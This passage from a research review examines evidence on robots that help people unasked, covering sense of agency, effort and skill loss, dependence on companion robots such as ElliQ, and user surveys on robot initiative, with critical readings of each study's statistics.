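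Starting the dial at a random value in each trial would help separate people's preferences from the effect of the default setting. People with a real preference would move the dial to about the same place wherever it started.

### Delaying the help

Another way to preserve the sense of agency is to change when the help starts. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025) tried this in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, using a simulated prosthetic hand of the type that the wearer operates by pulling a cable with the opposite shoulder. Twenty people without limb differences used a shoulder harness to control a gripper on a screen. When the object it held began to slip, they had to stop it as quickly as possible.

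In most conditions, the robot also tightened the grip after a delay of 0 to 600 milliseconds. People could feel this because the cable carried the extra force to their shoulder.

People generally felt more in control the later the robot helped, but at every delay they felt less in control than they did without help. Among the delays tested, ratings of control were highest on average at 400 and 500 milliseconds. The median reaction time was 380 milliseconds, so at those delays the robot acted at about the same time as the person or just afterwards. Ratings may fall again if the help comes later still, but the evidence for this is weak because the researchers did not directly test the differences between delays, and the decline after people's own reaction times was not quite significant (p = 0.061).

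Delaying the help also removed most of its benefit. Immediate help shortened the slip by 25 cm on average, compared with 2.5 cm for help after 500 milliseconds. Help after 600 milliseconds made no significant difference, although people believed it had improved their performance.

The researchers could not count caught and dropped objects, because the virtual object was infinitely long and never fell out of the gripper. At the simulation's top speed of half a metre per second, an object slips 3 or 4 cm in the first 100 milliseconds and about 23 cm in the first 500, unless the person stops it. A real drinking glass would be out of the hand after 500 milliseconds. Davis and colleagues expect people to react faster outside the simulation, and predict that the best delay for agency would then be 200 to 300 milliseconds.

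Earlier experiments had more encouraging results. Davis and colleagues describe a tapping task in which help that came close to people's natural reaction time made them faster without significantly reducing their sense of agency. They also describe a car-braking experiment with a similar result. People in these experiments could not feel the machine acting, so they may have mistaken some of its actions for their own.

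Delay is a less natural remedy for anticipatory assistance. Someone whose glass is slipping almost certainly wants to hold on to it, but a robot barista has to guess what the customer wants. If it waits until the customer acts, it is no longer anticipating. Huang and Mutlu's smoothie robot compromises by moving early but waiting for the request before it grasps anything.

### When help makes people feel more in control

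In some experiments, help strengthened people's sense of agency. Wen and colleagues had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square by pressing the left and right keys. The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after each key press, and the longer delays made it hard to steer. In half the trials, the computer helped by ignoring key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square when it was already heading roughly the right way.

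At the two longer delays, students reached the square faster with this help and felt more in control, although the computer was ignoring almost half of their key presses. At the shortest delay, the help made no significant difference to their speed or their ratings. (These delays reduced the sense of agency, whereas in the prosthesis experiment a delay tended to increase it. Wen and colleagues delayed the effect of the person's own action, while Davis and colleagues delayed the robot's, which gave the person time to act first.)

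Ueda and colleagues varied the amount of help more gradually. In two experiments, sixty people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar while a computer reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. People felt more in control when the computer removed 33% of the error than when it removed none. The feeling of control began to decline only when the computer removed more than 90%. When it removed all the error and the joystick had no effect, people felt less in control than without help.

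The arithmetic is much the same as in the robot-arm experiment. If α is the share of the error that the computer removes, then

cursor position = α · centre of the bar + (1 − α) · position set by the joystick.

Blending a person's commands with a machine's therefore does not by itself reduce the sense of agency. In the tracking task, the bar moved unpredictably, so people could not follow it perfectly, and the help brought the cursor closer to where they wanted it. People steering the robot arm already had good control without help, and could see the arm move in a different direction from the one they chose. They also knew that the robot was helping, whereas Ueda and colleagues did not tell participants about the automation. But knowledge alone does not explain the difference, because in a follow-up to the dot experiment, cited by Ueda and colleagues, help raised the sense of agency even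 when people knew about it.

Coyle describes an experiment in which a computer made targets on a screen attract the mouse pointer. People kept their sense of agency, as measured by binding, up to a certain level of attraction. Beyond that level, their sense of agency fell, even though the computer had correctly identified what they were trying to click on.

More control also does little to help people who cannot use it effectively. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 15 pairs of people tried to direct robots to fetch food and drink in a simulated kitchen, using their gaze and brain signals decoded by a computer. The pairs succeeded in 2 of 15 attempts when they steered the robots themselves, 12 of 15 when the robots found their own way, and 10 of 15 when the robots did everything after people had chosen the items.

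People's sense of agency did not differ significantly between any two of these conditions. The clearest tendency was for people to feel more in control when they shared the work with the robot than when it did nearly everything (p = 0.065), but most still preferred it to do nearly everything because that was easier.

These experiments suggest that help is most likely to preserve or strengthen the sense of agency when the task is difficult, the person keeps acting, and the help furthers what the person was already trying to do. A robot that finishes pouring a drink for someone with a tremor could meet these conditions, but one that starts making a drink before the person has chosen does not, because the person has no goal or movement yet for it to support.

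### Feeling in control and being in control

The dot experiment is the clearest case of people feeling more in control while having less. The computer ignored about 42% of the students' key presses on average, and only one of the 17 students noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot was heading for the square. With only a questionnaire, the help would have appeared to give them more control.

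Success can make people feel more in control even when their actual control is unchanged. In Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe's *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (2018), people steered a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. They succeeded if the target was white when the dot arrived and failed if it was blue. People reported more control over the dot after a success, although their experience of steering had been almost identical in both cases. A customer who likes the drink may also feel that they chose it, whatever part the robot played.

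Designers could also create a feeling of control artificially. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked people to stop a moving circle by pressing a key. They told participants that the circle would stop automatically in 86% of trials, whatever participants did. In half of those trials, the circle flashed white when the person pressed the key. People felt more responsible for stopping the circle when it flashed, even though the key press did not affect when it stopped. A household robot that beeped or nodded at every instruction might similarly make its owner feel more in control without following the instructions any better.

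To find out how much control people actually have, researchers need to record whether different commands would have led to different results. In the dot experiment, the share of key presses that the computer carried out gives a rough estimate. For an anticipatory robot, researchers could measure control with a candy experiment that uses randomly chosen arm movements. Asking participants how free their choice felt would also show whether those the robot influenced most felt least in control.

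People can also exercise control well before a robot acts. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey on household robots in which participants expected to keep a strong sense of agency with a robot they had programmed themselves, even though it would then act on its own.

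## Evidence on effort, skill and dependence over repeated use

Dependence develops over time, but most experiments with robots last less than an hour. A single session can show at most that people try less hard while a robot is helping. The few longer studies mostly measured how satisfied or lonely people were, not what they could still do for themselves.

### Checking circuit boards after a robot

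People often put less effort into a shared job than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether this also happens when the other worker is a robot.

Students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the board they looked at and for how long. Twenty-two students worked alone. Another 20 received boards that an industrial robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The researchers had prepared the marks, which covered every defect on the first 240 boards but missed 5 of the 24 defects on the last 80.

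Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, missing about 15%, while students working after the robot found 3.30, missing about 34%. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, took about the same time, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and sense of responsibility.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept up the routine of searching but took in less of what they saw. They cite a study in which most airline pilots looked at the display showing the flight mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If the same happened to the students, neither they nor anyone watching them would have noticed that their attention had slipped.

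Lack of practice could also explain the result. By the time the robot began to miss defects, students working alone had found dozens, while the robot had marked every defect for the other group. The students with the robot may have been just as attentive but less skilled. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by giving both groups a final set of unmarked boards and checking whether the gap closed as the robot group gained practice.

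The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The researchers had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible. But students signed up for either a "human–robot-collaboration study" or a "visual-inspection study", so the two groups may have differed from the start. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, and researchers found no difference in performance between working alone and working with a robot.

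Even if the robot made students less attentive, students and the robot together did better than students alone. On the last 80 boards, the robot's 19 correct marks and the students' 3.3 finds add up to about 22 of the 24 defects, provided the students left the correct marks in place. Students working alone found about 19 of 24 in a typical set. Reduced attention would account for roughly one missed defect, far fewer than the robot added. The loss would matter more if the robot failed more often or were taken away, but the experiment ended after about 90 minutes with the robot's marks still on the screen.

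### Patients who let the robot do the work

Stroke patients practise moving an arm or leg with a robot's help in order to regain the movement. If the robot does too much, patients reduce their own effort. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, calls this slacking and defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small. Patients can slack without intending to or noticing it.

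One explanation is that the motor system trades error against effort. It tries to move accurately but also to use as little force as it can get away with. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, a review of computational models, describes how Reinkensmeyer, Emken and colleagues used this idea to model people walking with robotic assistance. In their model, the force a person uses on each step depends on the force and the error of the step before. A simplified version is

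u(next) = f × u + g × e,

where u is the person's force, e is the error that remains, and g sets how strongly the person reacts to error. The factor f is slightly less than 1, so force fades unless error keeps it up. If f is 0.9 and the robot removes all error, the person's force falls to 35% of its original level after ten movements.

The remedy is to make the robot relax too. Suppose its force r follows a rule of the same form:

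r(next) = f_R × r + g × e.

If f_R is 1, the robot never relaxes its force. It adds force until no error is left, the person's force fades, and the robot makes up the difference until it does all the work. If f_R is 0.8 and the person's f is 0.9, the robot relaxes its force faster than the person does. They settle with the person supplying twice as much force as the robot, and a small error remains that keeps the person working.

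Engineers call this approach assist-as-needed. According to *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation*, the robot leaves patients in control while they can move by themselves and helps only when their performance falls below an acceptable level. Many versions adjust the amount of help after each attempt.

*Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* tested a robot that increased its help when a patient's movements became less smooth. A patient who slacked would have received more and more help. The help stayed level over five trials, which suggests that the patients kept working. But the test included only two patients, and five trials are too few to reveal a slow decline in effort over weeks of therapy.

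Clinical trials offer indirect support. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the comparison therapy. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a machine that moves a patient's legs on a treadmill, and did not actively address slacking. In the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while the patients stayed passive. These results fit the idea that patients recover less when the robot does the work, but two trials picked out by a researcher who helped develop assist-as-needed are not a systematic test.

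Robots that keep patients working don't necessarily produce large gains either. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (Balasubramanian, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 90 randomised trials with about 2,500 patients. Robotic therapy improved scores by about 2 points on a standard 66-point test of arm impairment, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks such as lifting and carrying objects. The overall figure does not separate robots that assist as needed from robots that do more.

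Help can also lead people to practice more. Reinkensmeyer argues that physical assistance lets patients succeed at movements they could not complete alone, which raises their motivation. A patient who puts slightly less effort into each movement but makes hundreds more of them may still improve more.

Two differences limit what this research can show about household robots. First, stroke patients are trying to regain an ability, so too much help slows their recovery, whereas dependence would mean losing an ability a person already has. Second, slacking in the model is temporary. When someone switches off the robot, the error returns and the person's force builds up again within a few movements. A lasting loss would have to come from a slower process, such as muscles weakening or a skill fading after months without practice.

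A household robot could follow the same principle by waiting to see whether a person starts a task and helping only if they struggle. The person would keep practicing the task, but the robot would no longer save most of the time that anticipatory assistance is meant to save.

### Three weeks with a robot arm

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) reports the first results of the three-week study that Collier and colleagues cite in support of manual control. The study is one of the few to follow people using an assistive robot over several sessions. Ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves, in one session of an hour or two each week. The researchers randomly assigned them to manual or automatic control. In manual mode, people steered the gripper and turned it to the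 right angle themselves. In automatic mode, they clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm fetched it.

At the end, people rated the arm's effect on their lives from −3 to +3:

| | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Mean | 2.19 | 2.00 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the manual group was more satisfied, although automatic mode took less effort. But mean satisfaction differed by only 0.19, and ratings in the automatic group varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.67). With about five people in each group, chance could easily produce this difference. The self-esteem ratings also showed the opposite pattern. Each participant used only one mode, so the scores do not show which mode anyone would have chosen, although Collier and colleagues describe the participants as comparing the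 two.

In interviews, people said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge in manual mode. In the automatic group, clicking more often was strongly associated with lower satisfaction (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the relationship was weak (−0.30). Kim and colleagues take this to mean that people are less forgiving of a machine's poor performance than of their own. That is plausible, but with only five people in a group, one unusual person can create or hide a correlation.

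The changes over the three weeks are more relevant to dependence. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), a later report on the study, found that the manual group learned a great deal, needing less time and fewer commands over time. By the end, the two groups took about equally long to complete the tasks. The automatic group became more consistent but showed no marked learning, probably because the arm did most of the work that the manual group had to learn.

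So the automatic group may have missed the chance to learn a skill they would need if the automation failed. If everyone had switched modes for a fourth session, the researchers could have measured how far behind that group was. Even that would have measured a failure to learn a skill rather than the loss of one. The arm was also purely reactive, moving only after a command or a click.

### Robots that start conversations at home

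ElliQ is a tabletop robot for older people who live alone, and it acts unprompted. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, launched it commercially in 2022. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues explain in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (2024) that it uses a camera and microphone to decide when to start talking. Several times a day it suggests a conversation or an activity, based on the person's habits, interests and earlier responses. It also gives health reminders. It cannot move around or fetch things, so people could come to depend on it for company, prompting or memory, but not for physical tasks.

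Fortune (2026) reports on an ElliQ user who appreciates that the robot remembers details about him but sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* reports that Washington State has approved payment for the robot through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nobody seems to have measured ElliQ's long-term effects on users' independence.

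#### The maker's figures

The most widely quoted results come from Intuition Robotics and its partners. Broadbent and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, report a survey of 173 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. Of these, 80% agreed they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, and 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better since they got it.

The study had no comparison group, and the robot itself presented the survey. Another 105 people did not respond. Respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents, so the survey probably under-represented people who disliked it. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge the possible response bias and call for randomised trials.

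They also repeat a claim by New York State's Office for the Aging of a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users, some of whom were also in the survey. The figure is probably the share of people who said they felt less lonely. It cannot be a 95% fall in scores on the standard UCLA loneliness scale, which run from 20 to 80.

None of these figures measures dependence. Some New York users interacted with the robot about 30 times a day, which could mean that they found it useful, enjoyed its company or had come to depend on it. One person in the larger survey had used the robot on only 18% of the days since registering. People who lose interest in a robot are unlikely to become dependent on it.

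One user's story illustrates how hard such evidence is to interpret. According to OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023), a woman named Worrell felt confident enough with ElliQ and a medical alert watch to cancel her deposit on a place in assisted living. *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) profiles Jan Worrell, 85, apparently the same woman. Staying at home made her less dependent on care staff but perhaps more dependent on the devices. Her story doesn't show how she would manage without them, or how much of her confidence came from the watch.

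#### Independent studies

An independent trial of ElliQ came close to the design that a study of dependence needs. Baycrest's registry entry for the trial, *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, lists 54 people enrolled between 2019 and 2020. Half were to receive the robot immediately for eight weeks and half after a wait. The researchers planned to measure loneliness at the start, in week 9 (when the first group returned the robot) and in week 18.

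Researchers therefore measured the first group before it used the robot, straight after, and about nine weeks later. But the second group had the robot during those nine weeks, so there was no other robot-free group to compare with the first. The trial also overlapped with the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have affected loneliness regardless of the robot. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The trial's measures include mood, quality of life and use of technology, but not whether people became worse at remembering or organising things for themselves.

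Independent studies of other companion robots have had mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness and depression improved more among those with a care robot than in a control group. It also describes a study of Hyodol, a talking doll, that found no statistically significant change in either measure. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* describes a four-week randomised trial by Murayama in which human operators communicated through the robot, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of a robot acting by itself.

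The longest home study here, *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026), followed five women aged 85 to 90 for 18 months. All lived alone and had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Each had a small talking robot called RoBoHoN. At the end, four wanted to keep it, and the fifth declined because its conversation was repetitive.

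Nagata and colleagues found no consistent psychological benefit. All five women scored lower for loneliness after 18 months than at the start, but three of them by only two to four points. Three women scored higher for depression, and the researchers link two of these increases to worsening kidney disease and conflicts at a day centre.

The study also included a withdrawal that could have provided evidence of dependence. The women had used the robot for two to five months before the researchers took it away for two months and then brought it back. The "starting" loneliness scores come from just before its return. If losing the robot had made the women lonelier, those scores would have been unusually high, and some of the later improvement would be recovery from the loss. This cannot be checked because the report gives no scores from before the withdrawal. The researchers also did not measure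 how the women coped after the robot was removed permanently at the end of the 18 months.

Long use may lead people to check a robot more closely or less closely. Nagata and colleagues cite a study in which the Hyodol robot reduced depression after three months but not after six, perhaps because the novelty had worn off. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), however, describes a longer study in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions. If people grow bored with a robot's conversation but trust its reminders more, they could pay it less attention and still rely on it to remember things for them.

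### Attachment to a robot

Some people become attached to robots that give them little practical help. One woman in the RoBoHoN study made a cushion for hers, and another kept something cool beside hers after it commented on the heat. When the researchers replaced the second woman's robot with an identical-looking one, she was confused because its count of the days since she had first switched it on had reset to zero.

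In a more extreme case, a care-home resident would not sleep without Paro, a robot seal. This shows that someone can become attached enough to a robot for its absence to disrupt daily life. We cannot tell from one case how often this happens, or whether the resident would have slept badly anyway or become just as attached to a soft toy. Paro also offers comfort as a pet does, rather than anticipating needs, so the resident's reaction is not evidence about what happens when a robot takes over people's decisions or chores.

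The distinction between attachment and dependence matters because either can occur without the other. A person might love a robot and still do everything for themselves, while someone who feels nothing for the robot that brings their pills every morning might forget to take them when it breaks down.

### Taking the robot away again

Besides testing people after the robot has gone, researchers need to measure them before they get it and while they use it. A comparison group is particularly important in studies of older people, whose abilities may decline with or without a robot. The effect of having had the robot is then

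(after − before) in the robot group − (after − before) in the comparison group.

Suppose people in both groups can do an average of 8 out of 10 morning tasks unaided at the start. Months later, after the robot has gone, its former users can do 6.5 and the comparison group can do 7.2. The robot group has lost 1.5 tasks, but 0.8 of that loss would probably have happened anyway, so the robot accounts for about 0.7.

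Researchers could measure the effect of having a robot by including a comparison group without one. To isolate the effect of unrequested help, they would need another group with the same robot set to act only on request. If both robot groups declined equally, the cause would be the help itself, not its timing.

Measurements taken while a robot is helping are easy to misread. People who no longer make their own coffee may have forgotten how, or the robot may have made it before they could start. Researchers could remove the robot on some mornings and see whether people start the task themselves, which would reveal any loss of initiative. If they don't, asking them to make the coffee would reveal any loss of skill. Asking people beforehand how well they expect to manage would also reveal any loss of confidence.

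People tested on their first day without the robot may struggle only because their routine has changed, much as a patient who has been slacking needs a few movements to build force up again. A second test several weeks later would show whether the difficulty lasts.

Taking a robot away may harm the people most likely to have become dependent on it. Nagata and colleagues recommend planning how to limit distress before removing a robot from someone's home. Researchers could test for dependence more gently with a robot such as ElliQ by leaving it in place and switching off its unprompted reminders for a few weeks. People would still have its company and could still ask it for help, while researchers recorded whether they took their medicines on time as often as they had before it arrived.

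## What people say in surveys and interviews

Few people have lived with a robot that does chores unasked, so researchers often describe one and ask people how they would feel about it. The answers can reveal wishes, worries and reasons that people's choices alone do not, but they cannot show how people would behave or whether a robot would influence them without their noticing.

### Four imagined home robots

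Yang and colleagues showed 21 people a video of a household robot called Stretch and asked them to imagine using four versions of it. The fully autonomous version does chores on command, but can also start one unasked if it detects a need. The user-programmed version learns chores from the user's demonstrations and then does them by itself. The other two act only when operated, one by a remote professional and the other by the user. Participants rated each version on six points, such as control, predictability and responsibility, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a sense-of-agency score from 1 to 5.

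They then modelled how the score depends on whether the robot acts by itself (A) and whether a third party programs or operates it (T). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the manufacturer counts as the third party behind the fully autonomous robot:

score = 3.37 − 0.87 × A − 2.00 × T + 0.98 × A × T

| Imagined robot | A | T | Predicted drop | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operated by the user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.37 |
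| User-programmed | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 2.50 |
| Fully autonomous | 1 | 1 | 1.88 | 1.48 |
| Operated by a professional | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.37 |

The user-programmed robot acts by itself, but it reduces people's sense of control less than half as much as either robot with a third party behind it, probably because it carries out decisions the user has already made. One participant liked being able to "teach it and test it, and also correct it remotely". Still, its predicted score is below the scale's midpoint of 3, so people did not expect to feel firmly in control of it.

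The last term in the formula makes the combined loss smaller than the sum of the two losses. If the losses added up, the fully autonomous robot would score 0.50, below the scale's minimum of 1. According to the model, once a third party is in charge, it makes almost no further difference whether the robot acts by itself. But scores this close to the bottom of the scale have little room to fall, so the survey could have missed a further loss.

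Participants who wrote that they trusted the third party gave scores about 1.25 points higher. That increase would raise the professionally operated robot's score to 2.62, slightly above the user-programmed robot's.

Only the fully autonomous robot could start a chore unasked, and it scored about one point lower than the user-programmed robot. But the user had also taught the user-programmed robot and could take it over with a controller, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from unrequested help. To find out, researchers could describe the same robot twice and change only whether it may start chores without a command.

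### More risk, less initiative

Participants also ranked the four robots for several household tasks. They most preferred the fully autonomous and user-programmed robots for watering plants and fetching the mail. For feeding the dog or playing board games with their sick mother while they were away, their most common first choice was the robot they would operate themselves. That robot was overwhelmingly their first choice for preparing a snack for a child with allergies and for fetching their own medication after surgery. They ranked the fully autonomous robot last for these two tasks, and one participant wrote, "I only trust myself here."

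People therefore seem willing to let a robot take the initiative when a mistake would have minor consequences. But the rankings of where people want control don't show whether control would lead to the best result there. Making a safe snack by remote control could be difficult, and some participants gave a lower rank to the robot they would operate because they doubted they could steer it.

### People who need help but do not ask

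A robot that waits to be asked is of little use to someone who is reluctant to ask. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025), 20 volunteers assembled a puzzle while a robot arm fetched pieces on command. The researchers had hidden one piece so that everyone would get stuck. Participants could call a human assistant outside the room by saying "need help", but they took an average of 2.1 minutes to do so after realising they needed it, and two never asked.

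In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they feared bothering the assistant and seven feared being judged. Many expected to have fewer such worries with a robot. Only six preferred a human assistant to help without being asked, while 11 liked the idea of a robot doing so. This suggests that people mind unrequested help less when it comes from a robot. The researchers go further and conclude that people prefer proactive help from robots, but the same number of participants liked the idea of asking a robot for help.

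Even that is based on what participants imagined, because no robot gave them advice. They really did delay asking, but they were laboratory volunteers, not factory workers whose manager might notice a mistake.

The interviews are more informative about the kind of help people want. Nine participants worried that a robot would step in too quickly, and five worried that it would help continuously. Seven preferred hints to complete help. Several of those seven wanted the robot to point out the missing piece instead of bringing it, which would get them unstuck but leave the work to them.

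### Wanting both initiative and control

People often want a robot to act without being told and also want to decide when it acts. *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four workshops in which 20 graduate students with experience in architecture or design invented uses for walls that change shape. One student sketched a kitchen wall that delivers ingredients and removes clutter during cooking. Another insisted that "it's mostly on the human to start", and some wanted both automatic movement and human control. The students accepted automatic movement more readily when it was temporary and easy to reverse.

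Older people expressed similar wishes about robotic furniture. For *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), Lee, Seo and colleagues showed four people in their seventies and eighties videos of a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things. All four wanted the cart to come automatically when their hands were full. They welcomed unprompted reminders to take medication, but in most other situations they preferred the furniture to wait for a request. They also often wanted it to ask before closing a drawer or moving.

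A robot that offers help and waits for approval, like the one that packs lunchboxes, can satisfy both wishes. Someone carrying shopping can still accept a cart's help. Satisfying both is harder when help must come immediately to be useful. One example from the workshops was a wall that catches a person who is falling.

Gonzalez and colleagues had another 12 people use a real robotic wall, which a hidden operator controlled. Participants had to make shelves emerge from its three columns and move them to the right height. When they could use only their voices, they did not mention a column in 38% of their requests for a new shelf and 70% of their requests to adjust one. The operator had to infer the column from their gaze, posture and earlier commands.

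The researchers see a paradox in people saying they want close control but leaving out the details it requires. The evidence for this is mixed, because the people who asked for control in the workshops were not the ones who gave the wall vague commands. Leaving out details is also different from giving up control. Someone who has just called for a shelf in the left column and then says "higher" has made a clear request. The wall must infer what the request means, but it does not have to act before being asked.

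### Waiting for a software assistant

People who get used to unprompted help may start to wait for it. The clearest descriptions of this come from a study of software, not a robot. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered general-knowledge questions on a computer while sensors tracked their mouse movements and their skin's electrical activity. When the software classified someone as struggling, it offered an explanation from a language model, which the person could accept or decline.

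The software timed its offers to match signs of difficulty in one block of questions, deliberately mistimed them in another, and timed them randomly in a third. People accepted 68% of the well-timed offers, 39% of the mistimed ones and 44% of the random ones. They answered 62% of questions correctly with well-timed help, compared with 51% with mistimed help and 55% with randomly timed help.

In interviews, 22 people favoured having the system start helping on its own, while three wanted more control over when help came. Some had begun to count on it. One said, "I was chilling because I knew the AI would help me anyway." Another said of a block in which help sometimes didn't appear, "I kept waiting for it".

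Liu and colleagues regard this waiting as a possible sign of over-reliance and a shift of agency from the person to the system. It could also be a result of the design. Participants who wanted help had to wait for an offer because they had no button to request one. If people still waited when they had such a button, that would be stronger evidence that unprompted help had made them more passive.

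### Older and disabled people

Most of these studies had small samples of young people. Yang and colleagues' 21 participants were all between 18 and 34. Eighteen were women, and most had little experience with robots. People like them can usually water a plant themselves, so a robot that acts on its own takes over something they already control. Someone who cannot do the task often has to wait for another person if a robot doesn't do it.

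This may explain why wheelchair users had a more favourable view of robot autonomy. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, Sørensen, Johannesen and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine wheelchair users aged 27 to 78 about a week after they had met a humanoid robot called EVE. The robot had tidied up, brought each of them water in a suitable container and done a task they chose. For much of the session, participants thought EVE was acting by itself, but a hidden operator was controlling it. In the last part, they knew they were dealing with a remote operator.

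They accepted remote operation for difficult tasks or emergencies but preferred the robot to act by itself for most things. Seven thought the robot could give them more freedom, because they could do what they wanted without waiting for an assistant, nurse or relative. One was tired of having people around all the time and feeling obliged to be pleasant to them.

The participants' preference for a robot that works by itself doesn't show that they want it to start by itself, because they had asked for the water. They also wanted the robot to confirm that it had understood, and one wanted it to let go of an object only after hearing "ok". The participants considered themselves better than average with technology, so other wheelchair users might be more cautious.

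How much help people need may affect what kinds they will accept from a robot. According to *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, independent older people preferred human help with most personal care, while those who already depended on help were more open to robots. The groups had similar preferences about chores, health and leisure.

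Older people in care may also disagree with those around them about how hard a robot should push them to accept help. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents, relatives, caregivers and others considered a robot that reminds a resident about a therapy session. All the groups agreed it should respect a refusal. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." But every group except the residents stressed that the robot should first try to persuade the person to go.

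A single setting for how much initiative a robot takes is unlikely to suit everyone, or even one person all day. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) reports that five people had little overlap in their preferences when each described how a robot should handle 74 to 85 household tasks. Agreement between two people averaged 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

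*Beyond Omakase* (2025) describes 13 blind and low-vision people changing how much control they took as they walked through a museum with a guide robot. They could follow it passively, ask what was happening or give commands. After asking about people nearby, they took command in 89% of cases when those people were standing in the way, and went back to following in 79% of cases when they were only passing by.

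### When stated wishes and behaviour differ

People may also want something different once they have used a robot. In the workshops on moving walls, one student warned that knocking over "even the tiniest thing" would permanently destroy their trust, but the 12 people who used the wall did not find its errors frustrating. This suggests that people may overestimate how much small mistakes would bother them. It is not direct evidence that anyone changed their mind, because the two groups were different and the errors were mild, such as a short delay or a shelf at the wrong height.

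The demand for confirmation may also weaken with experience. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, analysed comments from people who had tried a feeding robot. The robot brings the next bite when it infers from the user's chewing, speech and head movements that they are ready. Of the 15 relevant comments, 11 described feeling in control, although the users had given no command. Only two of the 17 users had motor impairments, so most could eat without the robot.

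Favourable opinions do not necessarily lead to use. *Acceptance of AI-based assistive technologies for autonomy support among older adults* (Thera, Ben Charif and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of people aged 65 and over, more than half of them about robots. Attitudes were generally positive, but use was low. Cost and poor access explain part of the gap, so low use does not prove that people misreported or misjudged what they wanted. Some positive answers may express a wish for a different life more than a plan to use a particular machine. In *Exploring Barriers and Enablers for the Intention to Use Assistive Robotics*, people with spinal cord injuries hoped for greater independence but doubted that such robots would deliver it.

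Researchers could test whether people's stated preferences match their behavior by surveying the same people before and after several weeks with a robot, and recording which unrequested actions they accepted, stopped or undid. Someone who asked for confirmation every time might turn confirmation off after two days, or someone who welcomed initiative might keep sending the robot away.

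## Models and simulations of robots that change what they predict

A robot that acts on its predictions can make them come true. Suppose a household robot has coffee ready for Maya at four every afternoon. Left to herself, she would have coffee on half the afternoons and tea on the other half, in no order the robot can detect. On an afternoon when she would have had tea, there is a 40% chance that she drinks the coffee anyway because it is already there.

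Let p be the probability that the robot's guess matches what the person would have chosen alone, and s the probability that they accept a prepared option that does not match. Then

measured accuracy = p + (1 − p) × s.

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.4, that probability is 0.7. Maya drinks the coffee seven times out of ten, so the robot appears to be 70% accurate, but she would have had tea on two of those seven occasions without the robot.

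The value of s is invented, and no experiment gives a good estimate for a real robot. If the nine-point difference in the candy experiment were a real effect of the arm, s would be about 0.14. But the confidence interval includes values up to nearly 0.5. It also includes the opposite reaction, in which people see the robot move, reconsider and avoid what it has prepared.

### Retraining on the robot's own influence

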